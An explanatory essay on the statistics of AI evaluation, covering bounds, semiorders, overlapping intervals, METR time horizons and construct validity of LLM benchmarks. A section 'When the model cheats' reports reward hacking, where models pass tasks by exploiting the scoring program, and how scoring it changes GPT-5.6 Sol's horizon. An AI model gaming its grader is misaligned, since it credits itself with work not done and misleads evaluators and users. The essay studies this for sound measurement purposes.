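Different analysts can get different answers from the same 100 runs. One counts disputed runs as failures and reports 55%, another gives them half credit and reports 65%, and a third drops them and reports 69%. Their range of 55% to 69% is narrower than the identification bound because none of them counted the disputed runs as successes. Adding more analysts can't narrow this range, and the range has no stated probability of containing the true rate.

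Manski describes the same problem in climate science, where several dozen groups have built their own models. Studies usually include whichever groups choose to take part, so the spread of predictions depends partly on who volunteered. Most studies combine the predictions into one. Manski and his co-authors argue for keeping all the credible models and choosing policies that would do reasonably well whichever model is correct.

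Averaging can be even less meaningful when the results measure different things. GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 average 81.3%, but the model didn't score that in either harness. The 20 disputed runs would raise a similar problem if the logs were complete and the reviewers disagreed about whether a shortcut counts as success. Then 55% and 75% would be the success rates under two rules. Better logs wouldn't settle the disagreement, so the evaluator should report both rates with their rules.

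### Ties that don't carry over

A coarse measurement can still rank some results. Luce studied this for preferences in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (1956), because people don't notice very small differences between options. In a *semiorder*, one value ranks above another only if the gap between them exceeds a threshold. Otherwise, the two values tie.

Suppose three models score 10, 12 and 14, and the test can't distinguish scores less than 3 points apart. The models with 10 and 12 tie, and so do the models with 12 and 14, but the model with 14 ranks above the one with 10. These results are consistent because a tie means only that the test can't detect a difference between two models, not that they are equal. Differences too small to detect individually can add up to one that is detectable.

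This example uses the same threshold everywhere, but some models have been tested far more than others. *Intransitive indifference with unequal indifference intervals* (Fishburn, 1970) studies *interval orders*, in which every result is an interval and one result ranks above another only if its whole interval lies above the other's. The intervals can have different widths, and a semiorder is the special case in which they all have the same width.

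The following leaderboard has five models, one of which, C, has had much less testing than the rest.

| Model | Score | Interval | Rank by score | Ranks that the intervals allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 72–76 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 71 | 69–73 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 67 | 58–76 | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| D | 66 | 64–68 | 4 | 3 or 4 |
| E | 61 | 59–63 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie wholly above its own. With five models, its worst possible rank is five minus the number whose intervals lie wholly below. B, D and E are in a clear order, but C's interval overlaps all three of theirs, so C could rank anywhere from first to last, which a leaderboard that lists it third doesn't show.

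The last column is correct only if all five true scores lie inside their intervals. With independent 95% intervals, that happens about 77% of the time. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence in the whole leaderboard needs wider intervals, which leave more models tied.

### Sorting models into levels

Evaluators can also sort scores into levels such as "low", "medium" and "high". This keeps the order between levels but loses all differences within them. *Quantifying Information Loss under Coarse-Grained Partitions* (Izumo, 2025) analyzes this kind of sorting, with school grades as the main example. If 70–79 is "good" and 80–89 is "very good", pupils with 71 and 77 get the same grade, while pupils with 79 and 80 get different ones.

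Any way of cutting the scale into consecutive bands keeps the scores in order. There are $2^{100}$ ways to do this for whole-number scores from 0 to 100, so the order requirement doesn't determine where the boundaries should go. Izumo therefore proposes comparing the divisions by how much information they lose, based on how well someone could reconstruct the original scores by assuming that they were spread evenly within each band. If most models in the "high" band are only just above its lower boundary, that reconstruction will overestimate their scores.

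Levels also can't preserve all the ties and differences in a semiorder. If three models score 10, 12 and 14, the test may be able to distinguish 10 from 14 but not 12 from either. An evaluator who puts 10 and 14 in different levels then has to separate 12 from one of them, despite the tie. Keeping both tied pairs together puts all three models in the same level, which hides the difference between 10 and 14. Readers therefore can't tell from levels alone whether the test can distinguish two models. If a model's interval crosses a boundary, even its level is uncertain, which matters most when the boundary is a danger threshold, as a later section discusses.

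### Why overlap doesn't prove equality

The interval-order rule is cautious. It avoids ranking models on weak evidence, but it also leaves some pairs unranked that the data could separate. Suppose one model succeeds in 60% of 200 independent runs and another in 70% of a separate 200. Their 95% intervals are 53–67% and 64–76%, which overlap. But the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{3.46^2 + 3.24^2} = 4.74 \text{ points}$$

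so the 95% interval for the difference is 0.7 to 19.3 points, which excludes zero.

Two scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap, because chance is unlikely to push two independent estimates far in opposite directions. If the estimates have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping when the gap between them reaches 3.92 standard errors, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero from a gap of 2.77. When the separate intervals don't overlap, the interval for the difference always excludes zero.

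A comparison on the same tasks can often detect a smaller difference, as it did for the Qwen model before and after its extra training. Suppose two models each try the same 100 tasks once, and model A solves 60 and model B solves 70.

| | B solves | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 58 | 2 |
| **A fails** | 12 | 28 |

The 95% intervals are 50–70% for model A's score and 61–79% for model B's. If the results are treated as unrelated, the difference is 10 points with an interval from −3 to 23, which doesn't show that B is better. But the models had the same result on 86 tasks, which don't favour either model, and B did better on 12 of the other 14. Comparing the models task by task gives a standard error of 3.6 points and an interval for the difference from 3 to 17.

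The two totals alone would not have shown this. If both models had solved the same 42 tasks, only A had solved another 18, and only B had solved another 28, the totals would still be 60 and 70, but the interval for the difference would again run from −3 to 23. To compare two models properly, readers therefore need the results for each task, which a leaderboard that publishes only scores and intervals leaves out.

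Overlapping identification bounds can mislead in the same way. Suppose two models take the same 100 questions, and experts dispute the answer key for 20 of them. On the other 80, the first model gets 55 right and the second gets 60, so their possible scores are 55–75% and 60–80%. If both models gave the same answers to the disputed questions, any correction to the key would change both scores equally, so the second model leads by 5 points on this test whichever key is right.

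An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that two models are equal. To show that they are practically equal, an evaluator has to decide the largest difference that would be unimportant, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin of zero. If the margin is 3 points, an interval from −1 to 2 supports the claim. An interval from −3 to 23 is consistent with equality, but also with a very large lead for one model.

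### Results that say "at least" or "at most"

Some intervals have only one informative end. For example, the earlier result that a model with 50 passes out of 50 has a success rate of at least 94.2% gives an interval from 94.2% to 100%. The 94.2% is a lower bound on the success rate, not an estimate of it. Likewise, the upper bound from a run of failures is not an estimate of how often a model succeeds.

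People make mistakes when they treat a lower bound as a measurement. Suppose three successive models have abilities of 2, 4 and 6 logits, and the next one passes every item, so the evaluator knows only that its ability is at least 7. If someone plots it at 7, progress seems to have slowed from 2 logits per release to 1. But the data are equally consistent with 8, which would continue the trend, or with 12.

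One-sided results also limit comparisons:

- A model with a success rate of at least 80% ranks above one whose rate is between 60% and 70%, and its lead is at least 10 points.
- A model with at least 80% doesn't rank above one with at least 70%. If those bounds are all the evaluator knows, the first model could be anywhere from 20 points behind to 30 points ahead.
- An average that includes an "at least" result is itself only a lower bound. An average that mixes "at least" and "at most" results is not a bound in either direction unless the evaluator also uses the ends of the scale.

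The way to improve a one-sided result depends on what limits it. After 50 passes in 50 attempts, more passes would raise the lower bound. In the example with the disputed runs, the success rate among the 100 runs was at least 55%, and only better logs could raise that figure.

Elicitation sets a third limit. If a model succeeds 40% of the time in one harness, its best achievable success rate is at least 40%, apart from sampling error, because trying other harnesses can only raise the best rate. But an upper bound from one harness doesn't limit how often the model could succeed in another. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing two settings, and more runs under the old settings would not have shown that the higher score was possible.

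## Task time horizons and their error ranges

METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, can complete software tasks that take a human programmer about 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval runs from 5 hours, less than a working day, to 66 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time work.

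METR wanted a measure that would last longer than a typical benchmark. METR researcher David Rein explains in a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), that the benchmarks of 2025 were clearly far harder than the problems of 2017, but nobody had a common scale for plotting the progress in between. METR chose human working time as that scale. In METR's original paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models then available, succeeded half the time on tasks that took humans about 50 minutes. For the best models, this 50% time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

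### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its results, describes a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. Collect tasks that a program can mark automatically. The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled professionals to attempt each task, and average the times of the attempts that succeed.
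3. Run the model on each task six times, up to a limit on time and text.
4. Look for runs in which the model cheated, and correct their marks.
5. Fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
6. Read off the human times at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.
7. Repeat the calculation on many resampled versions of the data to get an interval.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) write METR's curve as

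$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes humans $t$ minutes, $\alpha$ sets the height of the curve, and $\beta$ is the number of logits the model loses each time the human time doubles. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. Solving it for the human time at which the success rate is $q$ gives

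$$t_q = 2^{\left(\alpha - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right)/\beta}$$

At $q$ = 50% the logarithm is zero, so the 50% horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$.

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's horizon on METR's first suite is 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate and 27 minutes at 80%. These two points determine the curve, with $\beta$ at about 0.4, so the formula also gives the horizon at any other success rate.

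| Success rate | Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 on the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| 99% | 7 seconds |
| 90% | 7 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 20% | 52 hours |

The first and last rows are extrapolations and are not reliable as exact figures. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the estimate.

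The 80% horizon is read from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the data separately. If a model starts to pass a few very long tasks, the best-fitting curve becomes flatter, and the model's 80% horizon may fall even though it passes as many short tasks as before.

### How good the human times are

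METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of the times of successful human attempts, so attempts of one, two and four hours give a length of two hours. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR pays its testers $50 to $100 an hour plus bonuses, including one for finishing faster than everyone else. This pushes the times down. Counting only successes also lowers the average, because it leaves out someone who would have needed ten hours but gave up after eight.

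METR's testers have never seen the project before, which lengthens their times. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its times are probably too long for a professional who knows the code. *WeirdML Time Horizons* also notes that METR let its testers use language models on one group of tasks, RE-Bench, which would shorten the human times and hence the horizons.

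Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically has about four human attempts per task. METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

### What success half the time means

A two-hour horizon could mean that a model solves half of all two-hour tasks every time, or that it solves each of them half the time. METR's results for GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at 2 hours 17 minutes, fall between the two. Of the tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

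The same pattern holds across the suite. If runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right success rates, all of a model's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this happened 83% of the time. Success therefore depends much more on which task the model gets than on luck.

The 80% horizon, often read as the length of job that a model can do with 80% reliability, may be too long for that use. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that METR's 80% figures are about ten times too long because they describe tasks of typical difficulty for their length. Tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. The size of this correction is open to question, because METR fits its curve to the results of all the tasks together,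 so their variation already flattens the curve and lowers the 80% horizon to some extent.

### Where the width comes from

The ranges for three models from 2026 are so wide that the range matters more than any single figure.

| Model | 50% horizon | Range | Main reason for the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours | Few long tasks |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | Few long tasks |
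| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | One figure for each scoring rule | How METR scores cheating |

Modelling choices add some uncertainty to all of these estimates. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that results become more sensitive to these choices as the suite saturates. METR had just corrected a mistake in its use of regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following the data too closely. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. For Opus 4.6, a 20% change is two or three hours, which is small compared with its error range of 5 to 66 hours.

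Most of that range comes from the shortage of long tasks. METR needs some tasks that a model can solve and some that it can't, but Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) had already raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which narrowed the intervals for models at the time.

The way METR calculates the interval shows why the upper end is so high. According to an online summary of METR's note on modelling assumptions, it uses a *hierarchical bootstrap*. The tasks are grouped into 79 families of related tasks. METR draws 79 families at random, with repeats allowed, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It draws the tasks within each family and the runs of each task in the same way, then fits a new curve and records the horizon. METR repeats this many times, and the interval is the middle 95% of the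 recorded horizons.

If all of a model's failures on very long tasks came from just three families, about 5% of the resampled versions would contain none of the three. Those versions would include no failures on very long tasks, so the fitted horizon could be enormous. Only 2.5% of the versions exceed the top of a 95% interval, so these versions alone would determine where the top falls. Commenting on the Opus 4.6 result, Rein stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

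The early Mythos Preview result has the same cause. METR added it in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its suite. "At least 16 hours" means that METR's best estimate is above that threshold. It is not a lower confidence limit, since the confidence interval begins at 8.5 hours.

The intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 overlap almost completely, but a comparison task by task could still separate the two models.

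### When the model cheats

For GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule matters more than the choice of tasks. Models sometimes pass a task by exploiting the program that scores it, which researchers call *reward hacking*. METR looks for such runs by hand and with keyword searches and language models, and several people check each suspicious run before changing its score.

Sol's time horizon is 11.3 hours under the strictest treatment of its cheating, 71 hours under an intermediate one and over 270 hours under the most lenient. More runs wouldn't narrow this range, just as they didn't in the earlier example with incomplete logs.

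The curves are so flat that such a large difference doesn't require a huge amount of cheating. If Sol's curve had the same slope as Opus 4.5's, raising Sol's success rate on 11-hour tasks from 50% to 86% would move its horizon from 11.3 to 270 hours.

No rule for scoring runs in which the model cheats measures ability cleanly. If METR counts a cheating run as a failure, it may underestimate a model that might have solved the task honestly. Counting the run as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the run out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly when it gets stuck. For someone who wants to delegate work, it makes sense to count cheating as failure, because the model hasn't delivered what they asked for.

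### When a tenfold increase is a small step

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes the task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They estimated from the data how difficulty rises with human time, by fitting a flexible curve called a spline to the results of all the models at once. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes.

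Where difficulty rises slowly with task length, a small gain in ability produces a large gain in horizon. Suppose difficulty rises by only 0.2 logits between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and by 0.4 logits with each doubling after that. An improvement of 0.2 logits could then raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, while the next 0.2 logits would raise it only to 42 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

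To check that their curve wasn't just fitting noise, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Two versions of their method did better on all 12 measures of accuracy than a version of METR's method that gives all models the same slope. Much of the improvement came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. Some of the new estimates fell outside METR's published 95% intervals, which account for chance in the choice of tasks and in the runs but not for error in the curve's shape.

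The finding also bears on an objection Lewis raises in his essay on general capability. He argues that METR's scale joins two different sets of tasks, very short ones and much longer ones, so a change in the rate of progress could result from the switch between them. The flat stretch shows that the scale does bend in at least one place, but Nguyen and Fithian don't attribute the bend to the joining of the two sets. The stretch also lies far below the horizons of today's best models, so it affects how we read progress up to about 2024 more than how we read the newest results.

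### Why the trend is firmer than the level

Nguyen and Fithian accept that horizons have grown exponentially. Their method doesn't use release dates, so the growth can't come from their assumptions about time.

Many errors in the human completion times would not change the estimated growth rate of time horizons. If all of METR's times were twice as long as they should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would be the same. The growth rate would be wrong only if the error changed with the length of the task. For example, counting only successful attempts might shorten the measured times more for long tasks than for short ones. If measured time therefore grew as the true time to the power 0.9, a measured doubling time of seven months would be only modestly longer than the true one of 6.3 months.

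A reanalysis dated 29 November 2026, which examined the uncertainty in the human times, found that the doubling times were robust and the horizons of individual models much less so. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also treats its tenfold correction of the 80% horizons as a shift in level, and estimates that the shift would change forecasts by no more than about a year. The paper says its ranges are too narrow because it had to treat the human times as exact.

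The trend doesn't depend on any one part of the suite either. *How to game the METR plot* objects that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range of the best models' horizons in 2025. The tasks' topics were public, so a developer could train for them, even by accident. One reader replied that the case for exponential growth rests on six years of results and on similar trends in other datasets. Both points are valid, since 14 tasks are a weak basis for ranking one year's models but matter much less to a six-year trend.

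The horizon's growth rate depends on how the horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it by the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human testers. That horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The result depends on how often the testers failed, which isn't a pure measure of human ability because some of them failed by giving up, according to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper.

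It's also harder to show that growth is speeding up than to show that it is exponential. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (which rises to infinity at a fixed date). Since then, most of the evidence for faster growth has come from the newest points, which have the widest error ranges. The range for Opus 4.6 covers almost four doublings. Lee therefore concludes that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could be a statistical artefact.

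The ranking of the models also seems to change little between methods. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems and compared the results with those from a different curve, in which success decays exponentially with the time humans take. The two methods gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. According to the paper, such horizons still describe a particular benchmark and depend on the human times, the kind of task and the mix of attempts.

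### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, an assessment by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). It includes robustness checks, and its appendices cover task difficulty estimation, time horizon diagnostics and a modelling method labelled MCI. METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the old suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review report.

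The new figures supersede those from the spring. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a human about a working week. The time horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. At the original rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow about threefold.

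Two of the three figures for Sol, an older OpenAI model, are well above a working week of about 40 hours. Either those two figures are too high because Sol got too much credit for runs in which it cheated, or the new suite produces lower values than the old one. In both cases, putting the old and new figures on one chart and reading the difference as progress would be a mistake.

Longer tasks let METR measure longer time horizons, but they are harder to time. Few people can spend several weeks on a test task, so time horizons for the most capable models will probably depend increasingly on estimates of how long people would take rather than on measurements.

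The new results on judgment may be the most informative. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticized claims about AI progress, welcomed the more creative tests and said the results didn't surprise him.

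Training works best on tasks that a program can check, and much less well on tasks like choosing a research direction, where success may take months to show. This may explain the contrast. METR's older suite contained only tasks that a program can check. A model with a one-week horizon on such tasks may have a far shorter one on tasks that need judgment. It may have no meaningful horizon there if the time humans take on a task doesn't predict whether the model succeeds.

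### The horizon and real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin argues that METR's benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He relies partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work. The tasks don't involve working with or competing against anyone else, and they rarely require care with a limited resource or penalize mistakes. Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people.

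METR agrees with most of the first point. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real work and expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. It has also found that models do worse on messier tasks and score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check. The review of METR's original paper adds that models improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks, which supports the trend in time horizons but not their absolute lengths.

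The sample is unusual, since most of METR's testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Slower testers would have produced longer task times and therefore longer horizons for the same models. If the difference was about the same for short and long tasks, the horizon would still double at the same rate. Witkin's second objection is therefore a good reason to distrust the claim that a model can do 12-hour tasks, but a weaker reason to distrust the doubling rate.

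Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% is a low bar because succeeding half the time doesn't show reliability. METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. Even if that's right, the horizons differ greatly in length. On METR's first suite, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon.

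METR and its critics have since compared test results with real work. A March 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, its shorter research reports, examined code that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI. It reports that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is evidence against using the chart to forecast what AI will do in a workplace, but weaker evidence against METR's measurements, partly because Naam compares the data with extrapolations, some of which use scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Staff may also give a better model harder work, which would hide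 some of its improvement.

Measured horizons have sometimes been too low. A METR employee writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by February 2026 AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler, which translates code into machine instructions. Such projects would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than expected from the agents' measured horizons. Both were long tasks, but their very precise specifications made them unusually well defined.

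Human time may not be the right measure of difficulty for other kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that when METR tried the method on video-understanding tasks, human time had little relation to whether AI succeeded. Mertens and colleagues found a similarly weak relation across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The relation is strong in METR's software suite, except among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is flat.

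A model's horizon can therefore be too high or too low as a guide to a particular job. An agent with a horizon of 12 hours may finish a month-long project that has an exact specification but fail at an afternoon's work that depends on knowing what a client wants. To find out whether an agent can do a certain kind of job, an employer has to test it on jobs of that kind and have someone who knows the work judge the results.

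## What links an estimate to a named ability

An employer who tests an agent on the job itself doesn't need to know which ability the test measures, because the test is a sample of the work. But someone who says that a model can "reason" is taking an estimate from one set of tasks and giving it a name that covers many others. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about what justifies such a name, and their three main answers require different evidence.

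### A place in a network

In the early 1950s, a committee of the American Psychological Association tried to work out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test. Some tests are easy to check. A recruiter can compare aptitude scores with later job performance, and a teacher can compare a spelling test with the words the pupils had to learn. But a test of anxiety has no similar standard to compare it with. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), written by two members of the committee, explained how researchers could check such a test anyway.

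Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.) This number is enough for someone who only wants to predict sweating. But if they claim that the test measures proneness to anxiety, others can object that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also sweat when they fail. Cronbach and Meehl then imagine that the scores also correlate at 0.45 with friends' ratings of how tense the students are and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims or social class. These results would fit a theory of anxiety and count against the ambition explanation.

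On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the system of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A test measures anxiety to the extent that its scores follow the network's laws for anxiety. Psychologists now call a correlation that the theory predicts *convergent* evidence, and the absence of a correlation where the theory predicts none *discriminant* evidence.

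Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to estimate how valid a test is, not just declare it valid. Suppose a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, and the theory says that creativity is independent of it. The square of a correlation is the proportion of variation two measures share, so at least 16% of the variation in the scores, leaving out random error, has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory problem that calls for creativity, then at least 36% of the variation probably reflects creativity. Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the variation. As with the disputed runs, testing more people in the same way wouldn't narrow this range, but a different kind of study could.

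They also recommended experiments to check whether coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their test scores. If it improves both, the test still measures intellectual ability, but if only the scores rise, the test measures it poorly. AI developers could likewise train a model on puzzles that resemble a benchmark and check whether it also improves on other tasks.

The network account has two weaknesses. A failed prediction doesn't by itself show whether the test, the theory or the study's design is at fault. A network can also fit more than one attribute. If the most anxious students in a school were always the most ambitious too, correlations couldn't show which trait the test measured.

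### An argument for an interpretation

Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane shifted attention from the test to the conclusions people draw from it. They ask whether evidence and background assumptions support a particular interpretation and use of a score (Freiesleben, 2026, *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*). Cronbach and Meehl had already written that researchers validate a principle for making inferences, not a test. Messick and Kane built their whole account around this idea, and it came to dominate the theory of educational testing.

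The same score can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, as with GPT-6 Astra's score in the Standard harness. An evaluator who follows this account writes down the intended conclusion, lists every assumption between the score and that conclusion, and looks for evidence on each, starting with the doubtful ones. Messick also included the ethical consequences of using the score, such as what happens to people a test wrongly rejects.

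Critics object that validity now covers too much for anyone to say where an evaluator establishes it. Freiesleben mainly objects that the argument account says too little about the construct itself. An evaluator can list the assumptions behind "this model reasons well" without saying what reasoning is. Kane partly concedes this, because he thinks inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network to support them. For an ability like reasoning, the argument account therefore depends on the network account. Salaudeen and colleagues combine the two accounts in their framework for AI evaluation.

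### An attribute that causes the scores

A thermometer measures temperature because changes in temperature make the mercury rise and fall. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) applies the same standard to psychological tests. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The paper concludes that researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores, rather than how it correlates with other attributes.

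*Validity and Truth*, by the same three psychologists, states the idea as a definition: a test is valid for an attribute if and only if its scores measure that attribute. Validity is then a fact about the test rather than a rating of the evidence, so a test could be valid before anybody had shown it, and a well-supported interpretation could be false. The definition leaves open what "measure" means, and the paper shows that classical test theory and latent variable theory give different answers.

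Freiesleben thinks that this standard is too demanding for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in ways we would call reasoning in a person. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability*, who study which parts of a network produce which behaviour, have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as addition, the Golden Gate Bridge or facts about Paris, and nobody has found one for reasoning in general.

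This is a good reason to doubt that anyone can currently show a reasoning benchmark to be valid in Borsboom's sense. It is a weaker reason to reject his definition, because a defender could accept that we don't yet know whether such benchmarks measure anything. Freiesleben calls it overly restrictive to stop using ability words for models, because the words help people describe and predict what models do. But a word can be useful for prediction without naming something that anyone has measured.

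Causal evidence can also come from outside the model. The table lists what someone would have to show, under each account, to support the claim that ARC-AGI-3 measures planning. A rival explanation is that the scores reflect how well a model perceives the grid.

| Account | What would make the name right | Evidence to collect |
|---|---|---|
| Network (Cronbach and Meehl) | Scores relate to other tests as a theory of planning predicts | High correlations with other planning tests, and lower ones with tests of perception |
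| Argument (Messick and Kane) | Every step from the score to the stated conclusion has support | A written claim, evidence for each assumption, and a check of the perception explanation |
| Cause (Borsboom) | Models differ in a real planning ability, and these differences produce the differences in scores | Experiments that make planning harder without changing how hard the grid is to perceive, and the reverse |

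### Freiesleben's case for networks

Freiesleben prefers the network account because it avoids claims about what exists inside a model and still says what an ability is. He would have benchmark designers work in four steps:

1. Write down the network. It should list the tasks that make up the ability and say how the ability relates to others.
2. Build a benchmark for each task. Check that its items represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task, and that it predicts the outcome if people will use it to predict one.
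3. Combine the task scores into an ability score, and test whether abilities correlate as the network says.
4. Where they don't, revise the benchmarks or the network.

For reasoning, Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. The reasoning tasks include continuing a sequence, solving syllogisms and planning several steps ahead. In his example, reasoning should correlate with working memory and be independent of emotional intelligence. Some studies suggest that models reason very well but have poor working memory. That doesn't fit the expected correlation, so either the benchmarks or the theory must change. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first.

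He starts from a theory of human abilities because people who read that a model "reasons" will understand the word as they do for a person. He partly accepts the objection that abilities may be organized differently in models, but revising the theory to reflect this changes what "reasoning" means. A designer who can blame either the test or the theory for a mismatch could rescue almost any claim, so Cronbach and Meehl required fresh data to test a revised theory.

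Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have a network detailed enough to single out one attribute. Freiesleben replies that psychologists can't easily give the same people dozens of tests, but researchers can easily run one model on many benchmarks. The extra benchmarks help only if different abilities vary separately from model to model. If the best models are best at nearly everything, extra benchmarks will mostly repeat the same ranking and provide little discriminant evidence.

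### What benchmark designers report

The largest audit of this kind is *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 445 benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports its main results. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity, meaning evidence that they measured the ability in question, which leaves about 207 with none. Even the 53.4% is generous, since it counts any evidence, however weak. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

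*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review that found flawed tasks in seven of ten popular agent benchmarks. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks. On a retail benchmark, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. A score on such a test partly measures how well the agent works with a particular simulated customer.

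Caban also examined 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. Raw agreement can mislead because two graders who each pass 90% of runs at random will agree 82% of the time. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, so 26 out of 55 isn't an estimate for the whole field.

Many benchmarks also leave out the abilities that matter most for safety. In an analysis that Caban cites, researchers sorted 194,955 benchmark questions by the capabilities listed in connection with the EU's AI Act. They found no questions on self-replication, evading human oversight or autonomous AI development.

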